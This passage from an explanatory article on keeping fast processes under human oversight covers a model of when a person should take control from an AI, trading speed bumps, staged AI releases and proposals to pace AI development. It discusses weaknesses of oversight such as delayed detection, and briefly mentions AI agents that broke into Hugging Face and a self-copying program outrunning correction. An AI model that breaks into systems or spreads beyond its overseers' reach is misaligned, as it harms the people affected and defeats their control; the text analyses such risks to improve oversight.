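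The researchers then trained a program to decide when to switch between the modes in a simulated project. The table gives its score, which combines progress, risk and cost (higher is better).

| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with the person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Switch, without a memory of when incidents happened | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Switch, with that memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |

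When the person started in control, a policy that switched without this memory did worse than never switching. The option to hand over control is therefore useful only with good enough information about when to do it.

The best division of time between the person and the AI depended heavily on the risk and the cost. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 0.9 percent of the time if incidents triggered others half as strongly as in the basic case, 46 percent in the basic case, and 74 percent if the effect was one and a half times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75 to 125 percent of its basic level cut the person's share from 76 to 14 percent. A company that is under pressure to save money and gives too little weight to harm to others could therefore reduce human control sharply and still be following an "optimal" policy.

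The model's main weakness for slow oversight is the assumption that the overseer learns of incidents promptly. Yan and colleagues say that delayed detection could let incidents accumulate and make steady supervision more valuable than taking over after incidents. If an incident's influence fades within an hour and the overseer hears of it a day later, she takes control after the cluster of incidents is over. The model is also unsuitable for emergencies, because the overseer can set only the probability of a handover per unit of time. If the average wait is ten minutes, there is a 37 percent chance that she is still not in control after ten minutes. Yan and colleagues leave critical incidents to a separate override.

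### Slowing the machine down

Overseers can also slow the process instead of speeding up correction. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed this for stock markets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges normally handle orders one at a time, so a trader who is a microsecond faster can take the whole profit. Under *frequent batch auctions*, the exchange collects orders for an interval such as a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than a rival then gains from it only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which is 0.1 percent of the time, and otherwise the two compete on price.

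IEX, a US exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fiber. It updates the prices of certain waiting orders without this delay, so fast traders have less chance to trade against an outdated price. Opponents argued that the delay broke a rule requiring exchanges to make their prices immediately available. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the exchange in 2016 and treated a delay that short as negligible.

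Both methods reduce the reward for speed, but neither slows trading enough for people to supervise each trade. A tenth of a second and 350 microseconds are both too short for a human decision. Batch auctions also haven't spread widely. Cboe runs short auctions in Europe alongside continuous trading, while Taiwan's stock exchange switched in 2020 from matching orders every few seconds to continuous trading. Critics point out that traders can't be sure of a trade until the auction ends, and that if only one exchange adopts batching, it may lose business to faster ones.

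AI developers can slow the spread of a new system with a *staged release*. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest. In September 2026 it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days".

How much a stage helps depends on whether the delay comes from collecting reports or from understanding and fixing the fault. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000 each day, and the developer needs 20 reports to notice a pattern and then ten days to understand and fix the fault. With ten million users, the reports arrive within five hours, but about 1,020 people are harmed before the fix. If the developer first releases the system to 1 percent of users, the reports take 20 days to arrive, but only about 30 people are harmed. The stage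 has to last a month, however. After a week, the developer would have seven reports and might go ahead with the full release. A stage of a few days can catch obvious faults but would have been much too short for a problem like the one at OpenAI that took 55 days to recognize.

The broadest proposal is to slow the development of AI itself. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, but they did not. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the leading developer Anthropic, revived the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

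Slower development would keep oversight more up to date, because each rule, test and monitor would stay relevant for longer. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow 3.7-fold rather than 13-fold in the 15 months before new findings replace those of an annual audit.

Opponents reply that a slowdown delays useful applications and helps whoever doesn't take part. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Competition is a problem even for supporters of a slowdown. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate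 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported.

Another objection is that slowing development doesn't slow the systems already running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have worked just as fast if their successors had been years away. Slower development gives overseers more time to learn about each generation of AI, but they still need automatic limits on what it does from minute to minute.

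By early October 2026, the calls to slow AI development had produced more outside scrutiny than slowing. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On September 29, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on further talks. None of these measures limits how fast anyone may develop AI. OpenAI's pauses slowed some of its work, but the company imposed them after its own incidents and could end them on its own.

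### Comparing the remedies

The remedies act on different parts of the feedback loop:

| Remedy | What it changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting more gently | Gain | Errors last longer, and a process that grows by itself may escape |
| Faster detection and decisions | Delay | People can't get below seconds |
| Acting on a forecast | Offsets the delay | Needs an accurate model |
| Automatic inner loop | Delay, for errors it can measure | Shares blind spots and enforces outdated targets |
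| Batch auctions and speed bumps | Process speed | Still too fast for people |
| Staged release | Speed at which harm can spread | Each stage has to outlast the time needed to recognize a fault |
| Pacing AI development | Speed at which new systems arrive | Doesn't slow running systems and needs competitors to cooperate |

When a process grows by itself, slowing its growth helps as much as shortening the delay, because only the number of doublings during the delay matters. For the self-copying program, halving either the growth rate or the three-day delay reduces growth during the delay from 64-fold to 8-fold, and halving both reduces it to 2.8-fold. This is still just above the 2.7-fold limit for proportional correction, so the team would also need a slightly shorter delay or an automatic loop under its supervision.
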